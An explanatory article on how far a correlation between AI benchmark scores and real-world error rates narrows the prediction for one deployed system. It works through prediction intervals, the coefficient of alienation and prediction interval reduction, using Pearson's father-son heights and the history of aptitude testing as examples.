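# How far a benchmark score narrows the prediction of one deployed AI system's error rate

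## What a benchmark score is asked to predict

A company choosing an AI system usually knows how the model inside it scored on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, but wants to know how often the system will be wrong once staff or customers use it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical large organisation deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a score of 89% on pass@k, the share of programming problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and says that engineers finish their tickets 32% faster with the assistant. Even if both figures are right, the organisation still doesn't know how much of the assistant's code will be wrong, and has to predict this mostly from the benchmark score.

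A benchmark score can help predict a deployed system's error rate. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to raise performance on new, real-world tasks. But a tendency across many models can leave a wide range of possible error rates for the one model the buyer chooses.

### Scores, systems and error rates

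A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer to each problem, and its score is the share of its answers that exactly match the stored ones.

The benchmark score measures a model's performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. So a deployed system is a model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, users and tasks. Two systems built on the same model can have different error rates.

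A deployed system's real-world error rate is the share of its outputs, on the tasks people give it, that are wrong by a stated standard. If a coding assistant handles 2,000 requests in a month and reviewers find 240 of the results wrong, the rate is 12%. The definition has to include the standard because a reviewer who rejects only code that fails its tests and one who also rejects code with a security hole can report different rates for the same 2,000 results. Subtracting a benchmark score from 100 doesn't give the real-world error rate. A score of 89% means the system failed 11% of the benchmark's tasks under the benchmark's rule, but engineers using the system will give it other tasks and judge the results by other rules.

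### Drawing a line from score to error rate

Suppose that somebody has measured both numbers for five deployed systems. The figures below are invented, and tidier than real ones would be.

| System | Benchmark score | Real-world error rate | Prediction from the score | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 24% | 22% | +2 |
| B | 60 | 17% | 19% | −2 |
| C | 70 | 17% | 16% | +1 |
| D | 80 | 9% | 13% | −4 |
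| E | 90 | 13% | 10% | +3 |

The average error rate is 16%. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual systems lie from that average, is 5.0 percentage points. It is the square root of the average squared distance from 16%. Someone who didn't know the benchmark scores would do best to guess 16% for every system, and would typically miss by about 5 points.

The correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 or −1 means every system lies exactly on a line. To compute it, we express each score and each error rate as the number of standard deviations above or below its average across systems, multiply the two numbers for each system, and average the products. For the five systems, r = −0.85, which is negative because systems with higher scores tend to have lower error rates.

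The regression line is the straight line that makes the squared misses as small as possible in total. In this example it is

predicted error rate = 37 − 0.3 × score,

so ten more points on the benchmark lower the predicted error rate by three points. What remains for each system, its actual error rate minus the predicted one, is the residual. System D makes 4 points fewer errors than its score would suggest and system E makes 3 points more. The standard deviation of the residuals is 2.6 points, against 5.0 for the error rates themselves. So a correlation of −0.85, which most people would call strong, still leaves about half of the original spread in place. Two measures, the coefficient of alienation (κ) and the prediction interval reduction (PIR), express that comparison as a single number. Even the 2.6 is a little flattering, since these same five systems determined where the line runs,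 and it would usually miss a sixth system by more.

A correlation also depends on its reference population, the set of systems used to compute it. Among systems C, D and E alone, r is −0.5, although nothing about those three systems has changed. A correlation computed over strong and weak models together may therefore mislead a buyer whose shortlist contains only high scorers.

### An average and a single case

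Predictions from data like these can use two kinds of interval, and confusing them is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose 100 deployed systems use models that all scored 80 on some benchmark. Their error rates average 12%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

A confidence interval gives a range for an average. At the 95% level, its half-width is about 2 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of systems. Here that is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8 points, so the interval runs from 11.2% to 12.8%. If researchers repeated this many times with fresh sets of systems, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average.

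A prediction interval covers one new case. Its half-width is about 2 × s × √(1 + 1/n), which here is about 8 points, so the interval runs from 4% to 20%. The factor of 2 assumes that the error rates follow a bell curve, and the whole calculation assumes that the new system comes from the same population as the other 100. For a buyer with 2,000 requests a month, the interval runs from 80 to 400 wrong results a month.

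More data narrows only the confidence interval. With 10,000 systems, it shrinks to between 11.9% and 12.1%, because the average is known very precisely. The prediction interval stays at 4% to 20%, because individual systems' error rates still differ by that much.

Readers easily mistake a confidence interval for a prediction interval. In an experiment reported in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people shown 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for the treatment, compared with people shown 95% prediction intervals. Experts can make the same mistake. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. They found that charts showing only the precision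 of an estimate could lead these participants to significantly overestimate treatment effects. Participants had more accurate impressions when the charts also showed the spread of individual outcomes. Neither study concerned AI benchmarks, but a chart of average error rate against score, with a thin band around the line, is easy to misread in the same way.

Benchmark results sometimes come with an error bar. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the test could have contained. An error bar for the second quantity accounts for chance in which questions were included. For a model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, it extends about 2.5 points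 either way if the questions are independent of one another. It does not cover the error rate in use, because the calculation does not include the questions that users ask. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Which model, what average, what error rate

It takes different amounts of information to predict which of two models is better, how good models with a given score are on average, and what one particular system's error rate will be. But people tend to read a single correlation between scores and error rates as the answer to any of these questions.

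Choosing the better of two models requires only their order. The five invented systems make ten pairs, and in eight of them the system with the higher score has the lower error rate. B and C tie, and the score ranks D and E in the wrong order. Researchers who care about order often use a rank correlation, which they compute from the systems' ranks rather than the values themselves. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) uses it because people who select models by score need the high scorers to rank high on later tasks too. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes judging AI agents by how well their rank on one set of tasks carries over to another. A buyer choosing between two vendors for a fixed need can benefit from a good rank correlation without knowing either system's error rate.

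Estimating the average error rate at a given score requires the regression line as well as the correlation. If every error rate in the table were ten percentage points higher, the correlation would still be −0.85 and the ranking would be the same, but the average system would be wrong 26% of the time instead of 16%. Even when the line has a narrow confidence interval, the average is useful mainly to people who deal with many systems at once. An insurer covering several hundred coding assistants might reasonably plan on it, since the systems that do better than predicted partly offset those that do worse.

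Our buyer has only one system, so that system's deviation from the line isn't averaged out with others. The buyer needs a prediction interval, which combines the line with the spread of the residuals around it. Suppose the buyer can accept an error rate of up to 15%. The 100 systems that scored 80 have an average error rate of 12%, and the entire confidence interval for that average is below 15%. But if the error rates follow a bell curve, nearly one in four of those systems has an error rate above 15%.

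Practitioners seem to know this from experience. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who work with benchmarks in research, product development and policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute signal. For the researchers, beating the previous model was enough. The product and policy people also had to decide whether the better model was good enough to release, and mostly used their own tests for that. A poor score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it released. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a bad way to compare two people's health. The sample is small and entirely from the United States, but the pattern fits the arithmetic.

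### Criterion validity

In psychological and educational testing, the criterion is the outcome that a score is meant to stand for, and a test has criterion validity to the extent that its scores track that outcome. *Measurement to Meaning* applies the term to AI and notes that a criterion, unlike a construct such as "mathematical reasoning", can be measured directly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the version that matters to a buyer, predictive criterion validity, as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Here the criterion is usually the real-world error rate. The buyer doesn't need to settle the argument about constructs, because a test could be a muddled measure of reasoning and still predict error rates well. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

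Hardly anyone checks a benchmark's criterion validity, which would involve grading a sample of real outputs from each of a few dozen deployed systems by one standard, then correlating the grades with the benchmark scores of the systems' models. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared its results with a more realistic setting, though even that setting is a test rather than a record of what happened in use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

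Researchers who do look for a criterion often settle for another test, because tests come with answer keys. Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 models on four widely used common-sense benchmarks and eight "downstream" tasks, but the downstream tasks are themselves multiple-choice sets, the smallest with 31 items. They describe the link between academic scores and downstream usefulness as "relatively unmapped". The checks that Patel and colleagues propose likewise use held-back, neighbouring or reworded benchmark scenarios, and they concede that the existing evidence is too thin to confirm their position. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also observes that few benchmarks, if any, have themselves been validated, so a new benchmark whose results match an old one's may only be matching another bad measure.

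The outcomes are hard to obtain. Work done in use has no answer key, so people have to grade it and agree on what counts as wrong. NIST (2026) describes validated methods for measuring AI systems after deployment as still nascent. A hospital can grade its own chatbot's answers, but it has only one chatbot, and correlating benchmark scores with error rates requires many systems graded in the same way. AI developers know more than outsiders about how their models perform, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* much of this knowledge is undisclosed, although several companies have begun to publish data on how people use their products.

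## Heights of fathers and sons: how far a correlation narrows a prediction

Human heights are much easier to obtain than the error rates of deployed AI systems. At the end of the nineteenth century, the statistician Karl Pearson collected the heights of 1,078 English fathers and one grown son of each. The correlation between the fathers' and sons' heights is 0.50. Using these pairs, Piaget-Rossel and Rousson (2024) calculated in *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* that knowing a father's height shortens the 95% prediction interval for his son's height by only 13%.

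The calculation would be the same if the fathers' heights were benchmark scores and the sons' heights were error rates.

### From a correlation to an interval

If we know only that a son belongs to this population, the best guess for his height is the average, 174.5 cm. The sons' heights have a standard deviation of 7.15 cm, and in a bell curve 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The 95% prediction interval therefore runs from 160.4 to 188.5 cm, or about 14.0 cm either side of the average.

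If we also know the father's height, we can use the regression line to predict the son's. If we measure each height in standard deviations above or below its generation's average, the slope of the line is r (Nau, 2014, *Notes on linear regression analysis*). With r = 0.5, if a father is two standard deviations above average, we predict that his son will be one standard deviation above. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton noticed the same pattern in sweet pea seeds and called it "regression towards mediocrity", which gave regression its name.

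The line divides each son's height into two parts:

height = predicted height + residual.

These parts are uncorrelated. If the residuals still tended to rise with the father's height, a steeper line would fit better, and the regression line is by definition the one that fits best. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, so

variance of heights = variance of predictions + variance of residuals.

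Because the slope is r, the standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the heights, and their variance is r² times as large. That leaves a share of 1 − r² for the residuals. Taking the square root turns variances back into standard deviations:

residual standard deviation = √(1 − r²) × total standard deviation.

The factor √(1 − r²) is the coefficient of alienation, κ. For r = 0.5 it is 0.866, and 0.866 × 7.15 gives a residual standard deviation of 6.19 cm. So once we know the father's height, the 95% interval is about 12.15 cm either way instead of 14.0. The prediction interval reduction is the difference as a share of the original width, (14.0 − 12.15)/14.0, or 13%. In general,

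PIR = 1 − κ = 1 − √(1 − r²).

The 1.96 multiplies both widths and cancels, so the PIR would also be 13% for an 80% or 99% interval. Squaring r removes its sign, so the PIR can be calculated the same way for benchmark scores and error rates, which usually have a negative correlation. For the five invented AI systems A to E, which had a residual standard deviation of 2.6 points and a total standard deviation of 5.0, κ is about 0.52 and the PIR is about 48%.

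If a father is 160 cm tall, the interval for his son's height is 156.2 to 180.5 cm. If the father is 180 cm tall, it is 166.5 to 190.7 cm. The fathers differ by 20 cm, but the two intervals share 14 of their 24 cm, so a son of 175 cm would be unsurprising for either father.

Piaget-Rossel and Rousson also counted how many of the 1,078 sons' heights fell inside their intervals. The intervals calculated from the fathers' heights contained 1,028 of them (95.4%), compared with 1,023 (94.9%) for the intervals calculated without the fathers' heights. Both figures are close to the intended 95%, so both kinds of interval work, and the only gain from knowing the father's height is a shorter interval.

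This check is slightly generous because the line was fitted to the same sons, but with 1,078 pairs the difference is negligible. A bigger limitation is that 95.4% is an average over all fathers, so the intervals could be too short for the sons of tall fathers and too long for everyone else. That seems unlikely here, because the heights look close to a two-dimensional bell curve. The measurements are also a little rough, but this hardly matters for an interval 24 cm wide. According to Iowa Biostat's *Heights of fathers and sons*, Pearson recorded heights to the nearest inch, and the textbook version of the data adds random noise to make the values continuous.

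### Why r² looks better

Researchers more often report r², the share of the variance that the line predicts. At every correlation between 0 and 1, r² makes the prediction look more precise than the PIR does.

| r | r² | κ | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 69% |
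| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 86% |

At r = 0.5, the line predicts 25% of the variance and leaves 75%. But the width of an interval depends on the standard deviation, and √0.75, or 87%, of that remains, so the interval narrows by only 13%. The 75% is smaller than the 87% because variance is the square of the standard deviation, and squaring a fraction makes it smaller. If κ is the fraction of the standard deviation that remains and PIR is the fraction by which the interval narrows, then r² = PIR × (1 + κ). When the correlation is weak, κ is close to 1 and r² is nearly double the PIR.

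Variance also has awkward units. The variance of the sons' heights is in square centimetres, but a predicted height is in centimetres. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson compare using variance to working out the share of a budget spent on rent in squared dollars.

The total standard deviation can't be split into predicted and residual shares, because the standard deviations of the predictions and the residuals don't sum to it. At r = 0.5, the predictions have 50% of the total standard deviation and the residuals have 87%, which makes 137%. Their squares do sum to the square of the total, so r² + κ² = 1, where κ is the residual standard deviation divided by the total. For the same reason, r isn't the share of uncertainty that a score removes.

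In a bell curve, a correlation of r = 0.5 reduces error by 13% whether spread is measured by the standard deviation or by the average absolute deviation, meaning the average distance from the mean without any squaring. The reduction is the same because the average absolute deviation is always about 0.80 times the standard deviation. Abdi (2022), in *Coefficients of Alienation and Determination*, mentions critics who prefer the average absolute deviation, and writes that on this measure r represents the proportion accounted for "pretty well". That may fairly describe how much the predictions vary, but it doesn't describe how much error is left.

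The last rows of the table show that the PIR rises quickly as r approaches 1. Going from r = 0.9 to r = 0.95 adds about as much as going from 0 to 0.5. The psychologist Clark Hull wrote in 1923 that half of a perfect correlation is 0.71 rather than 0.5, because r² is one half at 0.71. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson amend this to 0.87, where the interval is half as wide as at r = 0. A buyer who hears that a benchmark has a correlation of "around 0.9" with error rates should therefore ask for the second decimal, because the score removes about half of the interval's width at 0.87 and more than two thirds at 0.95.

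### A century of names

Psychologists who tested job applicants knew all this in the 1920s. According to Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, Truman Kelley introduced the coefficient of alienation in 1919 and interpreted it slightly differently, as the correlation between the outcome and the residuals, which he thought of as "the other factors". If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with success in a job, everything the test leaves out has a correlation of 0.87 with that success, and Kelley thought those other factors were well worth identifying.

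Bingham and Freyd (1926) presented the measure to employers in *Employment Psychology*. They warned that a high correlation between test scores and success gives no indication of how well one applicant with a given score will probably do. They suggested comparing correlations of 0.10 and 0.30, which leave nearly the same spread (κ is 0.99 and 0.95), and then correlations of 0.75 and 0.95. Moving from 0.75 to 0.95 cuts the spread by half.

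In a 1928 textbook, Hull expressed 1 − κ as a percentage and called it "forecasting efficiency". In *The Differentiation of Vocational Aptitude*, an address to vocational counsellors, Hull (1930) said that most aptitude tests had correlations of 0.45 to 0.65 with the aptitude they predicted, and that people without technical training naturally read these numbers as the tests' efficiency. "Nothing could be more misleading," he said. The efficiencies ranged from about 10% to 25%, and probably no set of tests had ever exceeded 30%, which would require a correlation of 0.71. In the early 1930s Bingham proposed another name for 1 − κ, the "coefficient of dependability".

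None of these names caught on. One reviewer at the time found the concepts "difficult to grasp", and Hubert Brogden objected in 1946 that both κ and 1 − κ concern a prediction's error rather than its usefulness. P. H. Nygaard had already suggested r/(r + κ) as a friendlier percentage. It gives 37% at r = 0.5, but nobody could say what quantity this was a percentage of. The idea survived in places. *Correlation and prediction* (Johnston, 1993) recommended forecasting efficiency over r² to orthodontists, who were starting to use computer programs that made predictions from skull measurements.

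Piaget-Rossel and Rousson revived Hull's formula in 2024 and added the interpretation of it as the shortening of a prediction interval. This probably makes the formula easier to use, because a person can picture "the range is 13% shorter" in centimetres or percentage points of error.

The older term, "coefficient of alienation," has more than one definition, so readers who look it up should check which formula the source uses. Kelley defines it as √(1 − r²), while Abdi omits the square root and uses 1 − r². In Abdi's example, wind speed and daily COVID-19 infections in Brazilian cities have a correlation of −0.44, so r² is 0.19 and the coefficient is 0.81 on Abdi's definition and 0.90 on Kelley's. Using 0.81 as κ would give a PIR (1 − κ) of 19% instead of the correct 10%.

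### What has to be true of the data

The ratio κ needs no assumptions, because in any set of cases the residuals around the least-squares line have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) times the total standard deviation. Using the residual standard deviation to build an interval for a new case requires assumptions that Nau describes as strong.

Linearity means that the average outcome changes by the same amount for each extra point of score. A correlation can miss a relationship that isn't linear. Nau gives an extreme example: one quantity is exactly the square of the other, yet their correlation is zero. The relationship between benchmark scores and error rates could plausibly curve too, though less severely. If most models score above 95 on an easy benchmark, two extra points in that range may accompany a much larger fall in the error rate than two extra points lower down. A straight line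 would then be wrong in a predictable direction at both ends.

Equal spread means outcomes vary around the line by the same amount at every score. If the error rates of low-scoring systems have a residual standard deviation of 10 points and those of high-scoring systems 3 points, with equal numbers of each, the pooled residual standard deviation is 7.4 points. This gives a 95% prediction interval of about 14.5 points either side of the line. The interval would contain nearly all the high scorers but only about 85% of the low scorers, even though its overall coverage would be 93%, close to the intended 95%.

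Normality means that the residuals follow a bell curve. Without it, the multiplier of 1.96 may be wrong, and a few systems with very high error rates can lie far outside the interval. The PIR formula also requires the outcomes as a whole to follow a bell curve, because the interval calculated without a score depends on it.

The new case also has to come from the same population as the old ones, and data on the old cases can't test this assumption. If better food made every son in a later generation 8 cm taller than he would otherwise have been, the correlation and the spread would stay the same, but the intervals from Pearson's old line would contain only about 75% of the new sons, and nearly all the others would be above their intervals. AI systems change much faster than people. A developer may train the next model in a new way, or a company may give it tools that none of the earlier systems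 had, and only measured outcomes from the new systems would show whether the old line still holds. The correlation can also fall when the new cases differ less in their scores (range restriction), as it did for systems C, D and E alone.

### Small samples and curved relations

With 1,078 pairs, the position of the line is close to certain. With a few systems it isn't, and the interval has to be wider to allow for this. For one predictor the exact formula is

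prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here n is the number of old cases, x is the new case's score, x̄ is the average score of the old cases, and the sum runs over all the old cases. The residual standard deviation s is calculated with n − 2 in place of n, because estimating the slope and the intercept uses two degrees of freedom. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 and comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.10 for 20 cases and 3.18 for five. The 1/n allows for error in the overall height of the line. The last term allows for error in its slope, which affects the prediction more when the new score is far from the average.

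For the invented systems A to E, s is 3.4 points. A sixth system with a score of 80 has a predicted error rate of 13%, with an interval of 12.2 points either way, from 0.8% to 25.2%. Without the score, the interval is 16.9 points either way around the average of 16%. Averaged over the five scores, knowing the score narrows the interval by about 25%. The PIR calculated directly from r was 48%, so with five cases the reduction is only about half as large.

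That is an extreme case. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson simulated samples of 20, 100 and 500 cases, 2,000 times for each setting, and found that with a single predictor the simple formula was already close to the exact one at 20 cases. With five or ten predictors and few cases, it was too optimistic. A researcher who uses 20 models to predict error rates from ten benchmarks at once should at least start from the adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors. The formula also treats the cases as independent. If ten of the 20 systems are built on the same developer's models, the sample probably contains less information than 20 independent systems would.

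Piaget-Rossel and Rousson outline an extension for relationships that aren't linear, such as the predictions of machine-learning models. For the interval without a predictor, they use the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the observed outcomes, which doesn't require the outcomes to follow a bell curve. For the interval with a predictor, they average the widths over all cases, because the width may differ from case to case. The PIR is still the proportion by which the second width is smaller than the first, but r no longer determines it. An average width may also be of limited use to a buyer, who needs the width at one system's score.

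They leave yes-or-no outcomes for others to work out, so the PIR applies to a system's error rate over many outputs, not to whether its next answer will be wrong.

### Error rates around 20%, and error rates near zero

The table shows the 95% prediction interval for one new system from a large invented population of deployed systems. Error rates in this population follow a bell curve with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and all the assumptions above hold. The third column is for a system with an average benchmark score, and the last is for a system whose score is one standard deviation above average.

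| Correlation (size) | Half-width (points) | Average score | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | ±11.8 | 8.2% to 31.8% | the same |
| 0.5 | ±10.2 | 9.8% to 30.2% | 6.8% to 27.2% |
| 0.73 | ±8.0 | 12.0% to 28.0% | 7.6% to 23.7% |
| 0.9 | ±5.1 | 14.9% to 25.1% | 9.5% to 19.7% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a buyer who knows that a system's benchmark score is average still can't tell whether it will be wrong 10% or 30% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the range is about 14% to 25%.

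The PIR describes only the width of these ranges, but the score also moves their centre. Suppose the buyer can't accept an error rate above 25%. About 20% of all the systems are worse than that, but only about 6% of those with the good score are, if the correlation is 0.5. So a score that shortens the range by only 13% can still greatly change the chance of a bad outcome if it is clearly good or clearly bad. An average score doesn't move the centre, so the buyer gains only the shorter range.

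A bell curve centered on 20% with a standard deviation of 6 points puts almost no probability below zero, which is more than three standard deviations away. But many systems that people would want to deploy have much lower error rates. If the average is 2% and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the interval without a score runs from −0.9% to 4.9%, even though an error rate can't be negative. The other assumptions also tend to fail at low error rates. The rates cluster near zero and trail off on the high side, and good systems differ from one another by fewer points than bad ones do.

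Nau generally advises transforming data like these before fitting a line. The natural choice for low error rates is the logarithm. On a log scale, going from 1% to 2% is the same distance as going from 10% to 20%, so the interval runs from the predicted rate divided by some factor to the predicted rate multiplied by it. Suppose the typical error rate is 2% and the natural logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. Without a score, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 6.5%, a factor of 3.2 either way. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for a system with an average score runs from 0.7% to 5.5%, a factor of 2.8. The correlation must be between the score and the logarithm of the error rate, and the PIR of 13% is then the reduction in the interval's width on the log scale.

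If some systems have high error rates too, the logit is safer than the logarithm because it keeps predictions below 100%. The logit is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the error rate, and for small p it is almost the same as the logarithm of p. If reviewers find no mistakes in 50 outputs, the true rate might be 0.1% or 3%. Neither scale is defined for a measured rate of zero, so the analyst has to model the number of mistakes among the 50 instead.

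## Aptitude tests: predicting one person and choosing among many

Employers still use tests about as accurate as the ones Hull warned vocational counsellors about in 1930 to choose people. In recent estimates from HumRRO, an American organisation that researches hiring, the best predictor of job performance is the structured interview, in which every applicant answers the same prepared questions. Its average correlation with later performance is 0.42. Knowing an applicant's interview score therefore shortens the prediction interval for that applicant's performance by only about 9%.

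Psychologists mostly agree on the mathematics of aptitude tests, but they disagree about whether such a test is nearly useless or worth a lot of money. Some count how often the test is right about a person, while others add up what an employer gains by using it to choose among many people.

### How often a test is right about one person

Kennaway (1998), in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction*, took about the easiest prediction there is: whether a person will be above or below average on the outcome. If the correlation is positive, the best guess is the side of the average that the person's score is on. When score and outcome follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the chance that this guess is right is

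arccos(−r)/π,

where arccos is the inverse cosine, in radians.

The formula can be derived geometrically. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, the outcome is r × score + κ × other factors, where the other factors are independent of the score. If we plot each person with the score on the horizontal axis and the other factors on the vertical axis, there are equally many people in every direction from the centre. People with above-average scores are to the right of a vertical line through the centre. People with above-average outcomes are on one side of a second line through the centre, and the angle between the two lines has a cosine of r. The guess is wrong only for people in the two wedges between the lines. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60°, so the wedges take up 120° of the 360°, and the guess is wrong for one person in three.

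The same formula gives the chance of putting two randomly chosen people in the right order, because the difference between their scores has the same correlation r with the difference between their outcomes. So it also applies to choosing the better of two AI systems.

| Correlation | Right side of the average, or right order of a pair | Cases whose side is at least 95% certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | practically none |
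| 0.5 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 0.73 | 76% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 81% |

Scientists commonly ask for 95% confidence before announcing a trend. For a person to be that confident that the test had put them on the right side of the average, the correlation would have to be 0.988. Kennaway compares taking an aptitude test to entering a lottery biased in the applicant's favour. The employer is more like the casino, which need not care about any single bet.

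Strong correlations look more useful in the last column of the table. People with extreme scores are easier to classify, so an organisation could rely on the score for them and measure the outcome directly for everyone else. This would save up to 43% of the direct measurements at r = 0.9, but almost none at r = 0.5.

Other psychologists have examined finer predictions than above or below average. Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, divided both score and outcome into deciles. By luck alone, 10% of people would be in the same decile on both. At r = 0.5 the share is 17%, and at r = 0.9 it is 36%. Most of the improvement is at the ends. Someone in the top decile on the test has a 32% chance of being in the top decile on the outcome at r = 0.5, and 69% at r = 0.9. For someone in the fifth decile on the test, the chances of being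 in the fifth decile on the outcome are 11% and 22%. IQ and school grades correlate at about 0.5, so a student in the ninth decile for IQ has a 36% chance of reaching the ninth decile or better in grades.

Being in the same decile is a harsh standard, though. In the invented population of AI systems with an average error rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 6 points, the fifth decile is only 1.5 points wide. With a correlation of 0.9, the residual standard deviation is 2.6 points, so even predictions most buyers would be very happy with would usually be in the wrong decile.

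Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, divides people into thirds, which is closer to how people talk about low, medium and high. Conscientiousness and job performance have a correlation of about 0.25, so an applicant in the top third for conscientiousness has a 44% chance of being in the top third for performance, a 33% chance of being in the middle third and a 24% chance of being in the bottom third. At r = 0.5, these become 55%, 31% and 14%. According to Mõttus, in *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?*, the correlation must be about 0.40 before someone who is high on one measure has a 50% chance of being high on the other. Predictions are less accurate for medium scores: at r = 0.5, people in the middle third on one measure have a 38% chance of being in the middle third on the other, compared with 33% if the measures were unrelated.

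So a benchmark that correlated 0.5 with error rates would be poor grounds for telling a buyer that a high-scoring system is one of the good ones. But these counts give every mistake the same weight. Putting two systems in the wrong order does little harm if their error rates are 19.8% and 20.1%, and much more if they are 12% and 28%.

### What an employer gains by choosing

In 1946 Hubert Brogden, the critic of κ, worked out how much an employer gains by using a test to select applicants. Suppose the employer hires the top scorers, and their average score is m standard deviations above that of all applicants. The regression line has a slope of r, so their average performance will be r × m standard deviations above that of all applicants. With a perfect test, r would be 1 and their average performance would be m standard deviations above. An imperfect test therefore yields a fraction r of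 the gain from a perfect one. The structured interview shortens the prediction interval by only 9%, but it yields 42% of the possible gain.

The argument holds only if the regression line is straight and the scores and outcomes have distributions of the same shape. When the error rates of AI systems cluster near zero, the second condition fails and the share is only roughly r.

Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, use Brogden's result to argue against colleagues who judge tests by r² instead of r. If testing costs nothing, a test with a correlation of 0.4 is worth twice as much to an employer as one with 0.2, but squaring makes it look four times as good. The PIR exaggerates the difference in the same way when used for selection, rising from 2% to 8%. Oh and Le prefer correlations that researchers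 have adjusted upwards, as HumRRO's figures are, to allow for noise in supervisors' ratings and the narrow range of people whom firms hire. The adjustment makes sense for comparing tests, but an employer with noisy ratings will see a weaker correlation in its own records.

The gain can also be expressed as a success rate. Lubinski and Humphreys (1997), in *Incorporating General Intelligence Into Epidemiology and the Social Sciences*, describe a training programme that 30% of applicants would complete successfully, and a test that correlates 0.30 with success. If the employer takes only the top fifth of scorers, 46% succeed. In 1994 the president of the US National Academy of Sciences had written to *Newsweek* that prediction by such tests was "not strong", because they accounted for only about 9% of the variation in job performance. Lubinski and Humphreys reply that this is irrelevant when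 training is expensive. The success rate doesn't, however, count the rejected applicants who would have done well. In the conscientiousness example, Mõttus points out that an employer that considers only the top third of applicants turns away 56% of the high performers.

At r = 0.5, a buyer who takes the higher scorer of two AI systems from the 20% population gets the better system 67% of the time, a third of the way from a coin toss to certainty. The buyer's error rate is on average 1.7 points lower than with a coin toss, which is half the 3.4-point reduction a perfect test would give. The buyer gets this much of the reduction despite often choosing wrongly because the score tends to misorder systems with similar error rates, where choosing the worse one adds few errors.

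### Averages over many people

Weak correlations can also give very accurate forecasts of group averages. Lubinski and Humphreys used data from Project Talent, a national survey, on about 95,000 American students in their last year of high school. They divided the students into 20 bands by general intelligence, each a fifth of a standard deviation wide, and calculated the average socioeconomic status of the students' families in each band. The correlation between intelligence and family status was 0.42 across individual students and above 0.99 across the 20 band averages.

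Each student is as hard to predict in the second calculation as in the first. At r = 0.42, the residual standard deviation for one student is 0.91 of the original. For the average of 2,000 students it is about 0.02, because students above the line offset those below it. The averages therefore lie almost exactly on the line, and with enough students in each band they would do so even if r were 0.1. Lubinski and Humphreys say that the graph contains no information beyond the ordinary correlation. They recommend it because it makes the trend easier to see for policymakers who deal with whole populations. Their example is smoking in pregnancy and low birth weight. The correlation is only about 0.10 when researchers sort each into two categories, but few medical scientists doubt that smoking raises the risk.

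If somebody grouped several hundred deployed AI systems into bands by benchmark score and plotted each band's average error rate, the points might lie close to a line whether r was 0.4 or 0.9. A buyer would need to see a point for each system.

### Picking the best of ten systems

Now let a buyer choose from ten systems drawn at random from the 20% population, using a benchmark that has a correlation of 0.5 with the error rate. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the top scorer therefore lowers the expected error rate by

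1.54 × 0.5 × 6 = 4.6 percentage points,

from 20% to 15.4%. A perfect test would lower it by 9.2 points. For a buyer with 2,000 requests a month, 4.6 points is about 92 fewer wrong results, for the trouble of reading a table of scores.

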